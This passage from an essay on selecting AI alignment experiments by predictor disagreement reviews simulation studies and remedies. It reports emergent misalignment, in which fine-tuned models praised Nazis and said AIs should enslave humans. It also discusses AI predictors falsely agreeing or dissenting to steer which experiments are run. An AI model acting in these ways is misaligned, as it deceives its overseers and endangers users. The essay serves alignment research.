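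They think the main result arose because scientists guided by theories collected less varied data, which became even less varied over time. They don't think it is ordinary overfitting, in which a theory fits its own data so closely that it predicts new data badly, because groups with smaller errors on their own data also tended to have smaller errors on the world. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the simulated worlds were harder than others, which would raise both errors together.

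### Four tasks from psychology

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested the same idea with theories that are easier to interpret. They took four established models of human thinking, treated each in turn as the truth, and had a program try to recover it by fitting a logistic regression to data from simulated experiments. The program started with ten evenly spaced experiments, then ran 50 rounds of ten experiments each, refitting the regression after every round. They repeated this 20 times for each combination of task and strategy.

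To choose by disagreement, the program fitted a second, simpler regression in which the factors didn't interact. It then picked the experiments for which the two regressions predicted the most different probabilities. This did worse than random choice on all four tasks:

| Task | Error, random choice | Error, disagreement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects into categories | 0.074 | 0.103 | 39% |
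| Choosing between gambles | 0.395 | 0.400 | 1% |
| Naming the ink colour of a colour word | 0.231 | 0.240 | 4% |
| Switching between two tasks | 0.047 | 0.064 | 37% |

On the switching task, the disagreement strategy's error grew as more data came in. Falsification did worse than random choice on three tasks and better on one, the gambles. Picking the experiments whose predicted result was closest to 50% did worse than random choice on one task and equally well on the other three.

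These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The regressions predicted badly under every strategy, so the study mostly compares ways of choosing data for a theory that doesn't work. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, but the regressions' error for the gambles is about 0.4. On all four tasks, the error under random choice is about twice the variance of the results collected that way. Always predicting the average result should have given an error roughly equal to that variance, or about half the error the regressions had.

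Musslick and colleagues attribute the disagreement strategy's poor performance to the narrow range of experiments it picked. The results of those experiments varied only 8% to 29% as much as the results of randomly chosen ones. But a narrow range of results can't be the whole explanation, because results from the 50% strategy varied even less on all four tasks, and that strategy usually did about as well as random choice.

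### How far the simulations carry over

Both studies tested the final theories on a representative sample of everything the scientists might have observed. This gives random samplers an advantage, because they learn from the same mix of cases that appears in the test. The test is fair if a team wants to predict a typical experiment, but less so if it is looking for rare and serious misbehaviour. A random draw also represents only the pool it comes from, and people write down the candidates in that pool with theories in mind. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly random experimentation may be impossible.

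The psychology tasks had only three to six factors, each with a fixed range, and the program could make 500 observations. A regression with four factors and all their interactions has only 16 coefficients, so 500 random observations were plenty, and careful selection could improve little on them. That doesn't apply to an alignment team that can do only 20 training runs from a pool of hundreds. The artificial worlds had up to 100 dimensions, but a scientist controlled only one of them in each experiment.

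Dubova and colleagues compared the predictions of two theories, and Musslick and colleagues used the squared difference between two predicted probabilities. Neither study used expected information gain. The squared difference is close to Hunter and Reiner's rule from 1965, which Box and Hill criticised for ignoring noise. The psychology tasks had little noise, so ignoring it probably did little harm. A bigger problem is that the program never stopped comparing the same two regressions. Once the results clearly favoured one, the expected information gain from comparing them would have dropped towards zero, and the program would have needed a new model to compare with the favoured one when choosing experiments.

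Finally, the simulated scientists could look for disagreement only among past observations, and then made a new observation nearby. A committee that ranks a pool of experiments can choose one unlike any before it. The simulated strategy is therefore more like running further variations on the dataset that caused the most disagreement last month. Teams do work this way, but the five-step loop doesn't require it.

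Given these objections, the results might not apply to a well-designed committee. Dubova and colleagues note that the active learning algorithms proven to work rarely resemble the strategies they tested, and Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. But one problem would remain even with a large pool and the right formula.

### A straight line through a curve

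Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse what happens when researchers choose experiments by expected information gain and none of their theories is true. One of their test problems is simple enough to work through by hand. The truth is the curve

y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x²

for x between −4 and 4, but the researchers consider only straight lines.

Straight lines with different slopes differ most at the ends of the range, so choosing by disagreement among a committee of them will keep selecting measurements at x = −4 and x = 4. But the true function is a curve that is higher between those points, and the line through the two end points predicts −7 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. If the true function were a straight line, measuring only at the ends would be excellent, because the estimated slope would have a third of the variance that it would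 have with the same number of noisy measurements spread evenly.

Let "best" be the line with the smallest average squared error over all the cases that matter, here the whole range. The fitted line's error at any point is the sum of two differences:

fitted − truth = (fitted − best) + (best − truth)

Squaring this and averaging over the cases that matter gives

error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (fitted − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth)(fitted − best)

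Tang and colleagues call the first part misspecification bias. It is the error that remains even with the best theory in the family, so no choice of experiments can reduce it. The second part, estimation bias, comes from learning a theory other than the best one. The third part measures whether these two errors tend to be in the same direction. For straight lines it is always zero, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with any other line.

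Leaving out measurement noise, we can calculate the other two parts for several choices of x:

| Measurements | Fitted line | Error on those measurements | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | −1.67 + 2x | 5.7 | 5.7 + 0 = 5.7 |
| Half at each end | −7 + 2x | 0 | 5.7 + 28.4 = 34.1 |
| 90% at the ends, 10% spread evenly | −6.47 + 2x | 3.1 | 5.7 + 23.0 = 28.7 |
| Half at 3, half at 4 | 7 − 1.5x | 0 | 5.7 + 140.4 = 146.1 |

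Dubova and colleagues found this pattern. The chosen measurements are easier to explain than evenly spread ones, but the line fitted to them is much less accurate everywhere else. Collecting more measurements at the ends only makes the researchers more confident in the wrong line. The last row, in which all the measurements are close together, has the largest error and a slope with the wrong sign.

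The third row shows why picking a tenth of the experiments at random didn't rescue the simulated scientists. If researchers simply add the random results to the rest, the other 90% still determine where the line goes. The random results would have been more useful as a separate test, since the line misses them by 28.7 on average and the measurements at the ends by only 0.3. (A random share can also serve as a check on unanimous forecasts.)

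Outside straight-line fitting, the third part of the error can raise or lower the total. Suppose a certain kind of dataset makes models deceptive half the time, and the best theory in the family gives this a probability of 0.4, which is 0.1 too low. If the team's fitted theory gives 0.3, it is another 0.1 too low, and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04. If the fitted theory gives 0.5, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0, but the prediction is correct only because the two mistakes cancel.

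Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error that grows with how unrepresentative the chosen experiments are. They measure this by dividing each kind of case's share of the cases that matter by its share of the chosen experiments, then taking the largest ratio. If half the cases that matter belong to a kind that makes up a tenth of the experiments, the largest ratio is at least five, and the limit is at least five times as high as for a representative choice. How close actual errors come to this limit is unknown.

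So the damage occurs only when every candidate theory is false and the chosen experiments are unrepresentative. When Tang and colleagues had their program fit the right kind of curve, unrepresentative measurements did no noticeable harm. The exponential savings of query by committee also depend on the true rule being among the candidates, as it was for the yeast robot.

Even one committee member that allowed for curves would have helped. After measurements at both ends, the curves that still fit differ most in the middle of the range, so the committee's disagreement would put the next measurement there. Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake by assuming that deception rises in proportion to the share of bad training examples. If every committee member shared this assumption, the researchers would compare datasets with no bad examples to datasets with only bad examples. They could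 then miss that most of the damage comes from the first few per cent. The committee needs at least one member that allows for the possibility that the effect might level off.

### Experiments that attract attention and teach nothing

A committee can also pick experiments that nobody can learn from, which wastes the budget. Karamcheti and colleagues found in 2021 that active learning methods often did no better than random choice at training programs to answer questions about pictures, because the methods kept picking groups of questions that the programs failed to learn, such as ones that required outside knowledge. Active learning worked better once the researchers removed such questions from the pool.

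Some candidates in a pool of alignment experiments might use datasets in a language that the deception test handles badly, so their results would have little to do with deception. Suppose 20 of 200 candidates are like this, and the predictors disagree strongly about all of them because each guesses differently how the test will behave. A team choosing 20 experiments by disagreement could end up with only these candidates, whereas a random choice would include two of them on average.

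Expected information gain doesn't prevent this, because these predictors confidently forecast 0.9 or 0.1, which makes it high. A better safeguard is to check, after a few experiments of one kind, whether the results have improved anyone's forecasts for similar experiments. If they haven't, the team should fix the measurement or remove all experiments of that kind from the pool.

Corrupted results can also mislead a selection rule. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) simulates a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. Choosing measurements by expected information gain normally leads the search to the area around each object. When some measurements were corrupted, the search wasted measurements and failed to find both objects. A selection rule uses the assumed model both to interpret past results and to choose the next experiment,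 so one bad result can lead to a series of bad choices.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make the chosen experiments more representative. Tang and colleagues multiply the expected information gain of each candidate by

1 − λ × (mismatch after adding it / mismatch before)

The mismatch measures how much the chosen experiments differ from the cases that matter, and λ sets its weight. Suppose one candidate is expected to yield 0.5 bits and leave the mismatch unchanged, while another is expected to yield 0.3 bits and halve it. With λ = 0.8, the scores are 0.10 and 0.18, so the second candidate is chosen. With λ = 0.25, they are 0.38 and 0.26, so the first is chosen.

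In the problem with the curve, this rule had a smaller error than either random choice or information gain alone. A second version did better still in all three simulated problems. It in effect returns to choosing by disagreement, because it adds a rival predictor, trained to fit the data but differ from the main one, and favours experiments where the two disagree. In two of the three problems, this version chose the least representative experiments of any method, so something besides representativeness evidently matters.

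The drawback is that someone has to decide which cases matter and choose the settings. Tang and colleagues have no systematic method for choosing the settings, and a bad choice can undo the benefit. When they made the true curve more complicated, both of their rules did worse than random choice at λ = 0.25. Spreading experiments out is also wasteful when the theories are right. If the true curve had been a straight line, it would have taken three times as many evenly spread measurements to estimate the slope as precisely.

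A team can instead correct for the choice afterwards by reweighting the results. Suppose it has run 16 experiments on controversial datasets, 12 of which came out "yes", and four on ordinary datasets, one of which did. The overall rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. If only a fifth of the datasets that matter are controversial, the rate should be

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%

Reweighting corrects the estimate but makes it less precise, because four experiments get most of the weight. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 11 points for 20 experiments chosen at random.

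Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of experiment the team never ran. When all the measurements are at the ends of the range, there are none in the middle to weight more heavily. A team that plans to reweight should choose experiments at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, rather than taking the top of the ranking.

Farquhar and colleagues derived weights of this kind for active learning in 2021 and found that using them isn't always a good idea. For large neural networks trained on little data, the bias from choosing examples can help because it partly offsets the bias from overfitting. The case for reweighting is stronger when a team is estimating a simple rate or fitting a small regression.

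Tempered updating makes the team learn more cautiously from every result. The team multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to the result, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Ordinary updating uses α = 1. After a "yes" in Experiment 1, ordinary updating favours predictors A and B over C and D by nine to one. With α = 0.5, the ratio is three to one, and the combined weight of A and B rises to 75% instead of 90%. If ten similar datasets all come out "yes", the odds favouring A over C are 59,000 to one instead of 3.5 billion to one.

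Barlas and colleagues treat this as one case of a more general method. Other versions of the method give less weight to results that are further from the model's prediction. This protects against corrupted data, and it helped the program find both objects in the hidden-object search. But it is risky for research on misbehaviour, where an unexpected result may be the most important one.

Tempering reduces overconfidence but doesn't necessarily correct a biased choice of experiments. If the team measured only at the ends of the range, tempering would still lead it to nearly the same wrong line, but more slowly. When the theories are right, the team needs twice as many results to become equally sure with α = 0.5. Barlas and colleagues point out that there are few methods for choosing α before any data exist.

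*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives tempering from a more general principle, worst-case design. An imagined opponent alters the assumed model, within a limit, to make the experiments as uninformative as possible, and an experimenter chooses the experiments that would still teach them the most. The experimenter's best way to update beliefs against this opponent is tempering, with α expressing how far they trust their model. At α = 1 they trust it completely, and the method reduces to ordinary expected information gain. As α approaches 0, the value the method assigns to every experiment also approaches 0.

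They tested the method on two problems in which the real data were noisier than the model assumed. The table shows the typical error of the final estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments:

| | Regression, random choice | Regression, best design | A/B test, random choice | A/B test, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust (α = 1) | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Partial trust (α = 0.237) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.073 |

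The best designs beat random choice even though the model was wrong, because, unlike in the example of the curve, it was wrong only about the noise. The relationship in the regression was a straight line, so the ends of the range were still the best places to measure. A team that doubts its measurements can keep choosing informative experiments and update less on the results, but it has more reason to spread its experiments out if it doubts its theories about what causes misbehaviour.

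Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that worst-case designs can be too conservative, and that nobody has settled how to adjust α as data come in. Their simulated A/B test divided 100 people between two groups to estimate the success rate in each. In one comparison, the setting with the smallest error (α = 0.147) put all 100 people in the same group. This did no harm because the researchers' initial beliefs about the success rates were accurate. If their beliefs about the empty group had been wrong, the experiment would not have corrected them.

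Worst-case design with α = 0.5 lowers the expected gain from 0.53 to 0.32 bits for Experiment 1 and from 0.029 to 0.015 bits for Experiment 4. The other two invented experiments, 2 and 3, stay at zero for every α. The opponent can only reduce the expected gain, so the method gives zero value to any experiment on which all the predictors agree.

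## When every predictor agrees and all are wrong

All four predictors forecast 5% for Experiment 3, so its disagreement score is zero and the team never runs it. If the forecast is wrong, the five-step loop may never correct it. Results from other experiments could change the forecast, but only if they bear on the same mistake.

Running the experiment wouldn't change the committee's weights either. If the result is "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies each predictor's weight by 0.05 and divides it by the average forecast, which is also 0.05, so every weight stays at 0.25. The team has seen an event that every predictor gave a one in twenty chance, and it still has no reason to prefer one predictor to another.

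A shared error, a mistake that all or most members make in the same direction, drops out of any measure of disagreement. We can write each forecast as

forecast = true chance + shared error + own error

Subtracting one predictor's forecast from another's cancels the true chance and the error they share, leaving only the difference between their individual errors.

### A result that researchers did not expect

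The discovery of emergent misalignment is a good example from alignment research. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant answers an ordinary request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. GPT-4o never gave such answers before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

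The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model is affected by the apparent intention behind the answers.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers. The blog post *On emergent misalignment* quotes team member Owain Evans describing the survey. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the survey "a little survey" and said people had not expected the result.

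Evans's descriptions don't include the number of respondents or their ratings, so we can't tell how close to unanimous they were. Ratings of surprise also aren't probabilities. And the list helped the respondents by describing an outcome that many of them might never have thought of.

*On emergent misalignment* doubts that most of the people who later called the result obvious had expected it. One commentator, Colin Fraser, claimed to have predicted it but was still surprised. According to the post, Fraser had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

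The peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* shows that the referees for *Nature* disagreed too. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought it was explained by earlier work, which had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that their models still refused most harmful requests and misbehaved in response to harmless ones. Both referees already knew the result, so their reports don't show what they would have forecast.

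### Four causes of shared error

The most obvious cause of shared errors is common training data, since language models trained on much the same text have the same gaps in their knowledge. We also can't find out what a committee of today's models would have forecast for the insecure-code experiment, because their training data probably include reports of the outcome.

Predictors with different data can still share a theory. In their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues concluded that a dataset must contain hidden malicious intent to cause emergent misalignment. A committee of predictors that accepted this would have given harmless datasets a low probability of causing it. But *Position* (2026) reports the effect after fine-tuning on two datasets without malicious content, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. Models gave misaligned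 answers in 5.9% of coherent responses (54 of 918) after fine-tuning on the aesthetic dataset and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after fine-tuning on the scatological one. An earlier study had found about 4% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

A third cause is that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. Evans knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment. But once researchers had the idea, it became useful for forecasting. In Chen and colleagues' forecaster, the score for the misbehaviour a dataset promotes most correlates at 0.79 with the number of different misbehaviours that appear after fine-tuning.

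Predictors can all be wrong about a new system because their experience comes only from older ones. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that training on insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. Anyone extrapolating from those models would have wrongly expected almost none in GPT-4o. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar error in a mid-2022 survey, in which machine-learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

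A team can reduce the first two kinds of error by adding members with different data or theories. But new members can't supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and experience with old models doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a new one.

### Would disagreement have selected the experiment?

Choosing experiments by predictor disagreement probably wouldn't have led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, because the experiment wouldn't have been in the pool of candidates. The slides call the finding "a coincidental discovery". The team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves lower than expected. The researchers then checked whether the models were in fact less aligned.

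Suppose somebody had nevertheless put the experiment in the pool, and ten equally weighted researchers had forecast its result. If all ten had given "yes" a probability of 0.02, the expected information gain would have been zero. If one of them had said 0.5 instead, the gain would have been 0.13 bits, more than four times the gain from Experiment 4 but only a quarter of the gain from Experiment 1. The experiment's rank would have depended on whether the committee included that one person, and even then it might have ranked too low to be chosen from a pool with many controversial candidates.

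A random draw from the pool wouldn't have found it either. The researchers found it because they asked a question about a model they already had and followed up a strange answer. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the first publication, Evans (2025) asks whether researchers could predict such behaviour instead of finding it by accident. Until they can, a team can make useful chance discoveries more likely by testing every fine-tuned model for many behaviours, including some with no apparent connection to the training data.

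It should also keep the results for different behaviours separate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in individual behaviours.

### Agreement on easy cases

Forecasts that agree often have small errors, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested the link between agreement and error on price forecasts. Seven AI advisors, all based on Google's Gemini models but with different investment approaches, predicted how much the prices of 232 assets would change over about three months. They repeated this for a total of four rounds between April and July 2026, which gave 928 outcomes.

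Ramdowar sorted the forecasts into four equal groups by how much the advisors disagreed, and compared their average forecast with a baseline that always predicts no change in price:

| Disagreement | Average error of the advisors (percentage points) | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second quarter | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

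The advisors' error doubled from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but so did the error of the baseline, which does not use the advisors' forecasts. The lower error when advisors agreed therefore does not by itself show that agreement is a sign of reliability. They mostly agreed about assets with steady prices, for which almost any forecast near zero does well.

Past volatility, which anyone can look up, picked out easy cases even better. The quarter of forecasts for the least volatile assets had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement. (Almost all of this advantage disappears without the first of the four rounds of forecasts.)

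Agreement about whether a price would rise or fall was no more reliable. When at least six advisors agreed, the direction of the average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. The majority's direction was right 53% and 54% of the time, respectively. Agreement appeared to help only because a few large forecasts can outweigh the majority in the average when advisors are split.

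These advisors had little skill. Their average error was 15.15 points overall, and the baseline's was 14.99. Half of their average forecasts were within about three points of zero, so their errors could not differ much from the baseline's. Agreement might mean more in a committee that forecasts well. The study also covers only four overlapping periods and one family of models, and Ramdowar founded the company that sells the system.

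Its method is useful for alignment experiments all the same. The natural baseline there is how often a behaviour has appeared in earlier experiments. Suppose a committee unanimously forecasts 5% for a large group of experiments:

| Baseline forecast | Actual share of "yes" results | Committee's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.070 |
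| 20% | 20% | 0.183 | 0.160 |

The committee is equally accurate in the first two rows, but it does better than the baseline only in the second. In the third, its confidence makes it worse than the baseline.

For each experiment, we have to subtract the baseline's error from the committee's error, then average these differences separately for experiments with high and low disagreement. If we only compared the committee's average error in the two groups, we would confuse its skill with the difficulty of the experiments. But we also need results from experiments where the committee is unanimous, and we never get those if we choose experiments by disagreement.

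### Drawing experiments by lot

The simplest way to get those results is for the team to spend part of its budget on experiments chosen at random from the whole pool. The committee's forecasts will be unanimous for some of these, and each of those experiments tests whether the shared forecast is right.

Suppose the team has checked ten unanimous 5% forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the chance of at least one "yes" is

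1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If experiments of this kind really come out "yes" 20% of the time, it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

So ten checks will probably turn up a surprise if the forecasts are bad, but they will often do so even if the forecasts are good. Learning only that there was at least one surprise multiplies the odds that the forecasts are bad by 0.89 / 0.40, or 2.2. The exact number of surprises says more. The last column of the table assumes that the team initially saw a 10% chance that the true rate was 20%, and otherwise trusted the forecasts:

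| Surprises in ten checks | Probability if the true rate is 5% | Probability if it is 20% | Chance that it is 20%, given this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 31% |
| 3 or more | 0.01 | 0.32 | 76% |

Exactly one surprise in ten very slightly favors the forecasts over their critics, because a true surprise rate of 20% would usually produce more than one. A team that abandoned its theories after this result would be overreacting.

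The team needs about 50 checks to reach a firm conclusion. It can then reject the forecasts if there are six or more surprises, and otherwise keep them. This rule wrongly rejects good forecasts 3.8% of the time and wrongly keeps bad ones 4.8% of the time. With any fewer checks, no such cut-off keeps both error rates below 5%. The team can reduce the average to between 20 and 30 checks by updating the odds after each check and stopping once they reach 19 to 1 either way.

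Larger errors are easier to find. If half of these experiments came out "yes", ten checks would produce three or more surprises 95% of the time, compared with 1% if the forecasts were right.

Even so, making 50 checks would take 1,000 experiments if a tenth of them were chosen at random and half the pool had unanimous forecasts. The team could get there sooner by drawing the checks from the unanimous experiments alone, although the checks would then no longer represent the whole pool. Or it could test each randomly chosen model for many behaviours. A run that tests 16 behaviours could provide 16 checks, but their results are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, they would count as only four independent checks, so the team would need 13 runs to get the equivalent of 50.

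The team should separate these results from the rest when it judges its forecasts, because mixing in a 10% random share didn't solve the problem for the simulated scientists.

It should also repeat any surprising experiment with a new random seed and look for flaws in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models with emergent misalignment at first seemed to return to normal after only a few good examples, but much of this effect was due to the length of the responses in the training data. With the lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

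### Unanimous forecasts with high stakes

Choosing experiments at random ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 if it is honest and −100 if it is deceptive. A team that believes a unanimous forecast of a 5% chance of deception expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 by releasing the model untested, and values a perfect test at 5. If the true chance is 20%, releasing the model untested loses 12 on average, and the test is worth 20. So besides choosing some experiments at random, the team should list the unanimous forecasts it relies on most, estimate what it would lose if each were wrong, and test those with the largest losses.

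Unwritten forecasts belong on this list too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, and used internally to measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended. Because the models played a part in developing the next generation, the assumption that they had no such tendencies was worth testing.

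### Leaving room for "none of these"

A team can allow for every member being wrong by reserving some probability for a hypothesis called "none of these". It also has to decide what this hypothesis predicts. Suppose it gets a weight of 10% and forecasts 0.5 for everything:

| | Expected gain without it (bits) | Expected gain with it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | 0 |
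| Experiment 3 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Experiment 4 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Experiment 3 moves from the bottom of the ranking to second place, and its result can now change the weights. A "yes" raises the weight of "none of these" from 10% to 53%, a sign that the team should look for new theories. A "no" lowers it to 5.5%.

However, the scores depend heavily on the forecast chosen for "none of these", which is arbitrary. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the gain from Experiment 3 to 0.017 bits. Using 0.5 for every experiment also makes the rule favour experiments whose outcome everyone is most certain of. A unanimous forecast of 0.1% would score 0.18 bits, nearly twice as much as Experiment 3, so the team might waste its budget confirming the obvious. Once the random share has produced enough results, it is safer to use them to set the forecast for "none of these".

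### Paying people to find exceptions

The team can also assign some members to find experiments whose results the committee predicts wrongly. It should pay them for results, because paying them to dissent would only lead them to invent disagreements. One way is to offer bets at slightly worse odds than the committee's forecast implies. If the committee gives an outcome a 5% chance, fair odds are 19 to 1. If the team offers 15 to 1, a member who agrees with the forecast expects to lose 0.20 for every unit staked, while a member who has found a reason to think the chance is 20% expects to gain 2.20.

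If a member is willing to bet, that is some evidence that the disagreement is real, and the team can run the experiment to settle the bet. Betting works best against errors that come from shared data or a shared theory, because someone has to think of the exception first.

### Searching for novelty

Novelty search needs no forecasts. The team picks the candidate least like the experiments it has already run, for example a dataset in an unfamiliar format. Betley and colleagues took a step in this direction by replacing insecure code with number sequences. They instructed a model to be evil and had it write the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911, then left those instructions out of the training data. GPT-4o still became misaligned after fine-tuning on the sequences, most of all when the questions were formatted like the training data. Control models trained on numbers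 from an ordinary assistant showed almost no misalignment.

Unfamiliar experiments can also be uninformative, since an experiment can differ from earlier ones in endless ways. In simulations by Dubova and colleagues, choosing experiments for their novelty did worse than choosing them at random.

The search can cover models' behavior as well as their training data. A team could ask every fine-tuned model open-ended questions and have another model select the answers least like any it has processed before. A person would then read those answers and decide which to investigate. This might have caught a coding model's answers expressing a desire to enslave humans, even though nobody had recorded a forecast about them.

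## When predictors can influence which experiments are run

Forecasts determine which experiments the team runs, so predictors with a stake in that choice have a reason to give a forecast they don't believe. A researcher may have built a reputation on a theory that one of the experiments could refute, or may want the budget to go to their own speciality. An AI predictor could acquire a stake if its training rewarded outcomes that some experimental results would make less likely.

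Suppose three predictors give an experiment a 5% chance of a "yes", and the fourth believes the chance is 50%. If the fourth reports 50%, the expected information gain is 0.18 bits, six times that of Experiment 4. If it reports 5%, the gain is zero and the experiment drops to the bottom of the ranking. A predictor can also move an experiment up the ranking by pretending to disagree. If all four believe the chance is 5% but one reports 95%, the gain rises from zero to 0.56 bits, and the experiment moves above Experiment 1.

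If a predictor falsely dissents, the team runs the experiment, and a "no" result would cut the predictor's weight from 25% to under 2%. False agreement carries no penalty because nobody ever compares the forecast with a result.

A predictor that pretends to agree with the other members lowers the expected gain most when they already agree with each other. In Experiment 1, the most predictor A could do was lower it from 0.53 to 0.36 bits, by reporting the average of the other three forecasts. A single predictor therefore has less influence over the expected gain when the committee has several independent sources of disagreement.

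*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care what a decision maker does with their advice. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains from overstating the chance of rain. A mayor who knows how much the booking is worth to the forecaster can cancel this incentive exactly by paying for accuracy and deducting that amount whenever the ceremony is held in the hall.

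If the mayor doesn't know the amount, forecasters still have some incentive to misreport, but it is limited. Suppose that shifting a forecast by δ away from their true belief reduces their accuracy payments by 100δ² tokens on average. A forecaster with a hidden interest worth one token would then lose by shifting the forecast more than 0.1. Boutilier shows that the payments need to be this sensitive only near the threshold where the decision changes. This is a reason for an alignment team to ask members to declare which results they would like to see.

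Unlike the mayor, who will find out whether it rained wherever the ceremony takes place, a team learns an experiment's result only by running it. This creates a problem even with forecasters who care only about their scores.

### Scoring only the experiments that someone runs

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect to get their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error has this property when every forecast is eventually compared with a result. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) examines decision markets, where this condition fails. Experts forecast what each available option would lead to, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Forecasts about the other options are never scored.

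In their example, a manager is choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the report didn't improve the forecast about B. If the expert instead pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast about A.

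The same thing can happen when a team chooses by disagreement. Suppose the budget covers only one of Experiments 7 and 8. The team pays the fourth predictor for improving on the other three. The payment is the squared error of their average forecast minus the squared error of its own. If their average is p and the fourth predictor believes q, it expects to earn (q − p)² by reporting honestly.

| | Other three forecasts | Fourth predictor's belief | Expected gain if it reports honestly (bits) | Expected gain if it reports 0.85 for Experiment 7 (bits) |
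|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.075 |
| Experiment 8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

If the fourth predictor reports honestly, the team runs Experiment 8. The predictor has no information about that experiment that the others lack, so it earns nothing. If it exaggerates slightly and reports 0.85 for Experiment 7, the team runs Experiment 7 instead. The exaggeration makes its report slightly less accurate, but its expected payment is still 0.3² − 0.05² = 0.0875.

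### Giving every experiment a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a lottery can remove this incentive. Every option must have some chance of selection, and the decision maker divides the score for the chosen option by its chance. If an experiment has a chance d, its average contribution to a forecaster's pay is

d × (score / d) = score

The chance that an experiment is run cancels out, so a forecaster expects to earn the same as if the team ran every experiment, and gains nothing by changing that chance. Suppose the team runs the higher-ranked of the two experiments with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports honestly, Experiment 7 now has a 10% chance of being run and a tenfold payment, which is worth 0.09 on average. Exaggerating is still worth 0.0875, so the forecaster earns slightly more by being honest.

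The paper also proves that a payment rule can make honest reporting strictly best only if every experiment has some chance of being run. If two forecasters disagree only about an experiment that the team will certainly not run, both expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer reporting their own belief. A flat fee would avoid rewarding lies, but it wouldn't reward accuracy either.

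The drawback is that payments for unlikely experiments become very large. If an experiment has a 1% chance of being run, its payment is multiplied by 100. Suppose a team will run one of 200 experiments, and the largest possible payment for each is $50 before scaling. With $10,000 to cover the worst case, the team must give every experiment the same 0.5% chance, so the forecasts can't influence the choice. With $100,000, it can give the top-ranked experiment a chance of just over 90%.

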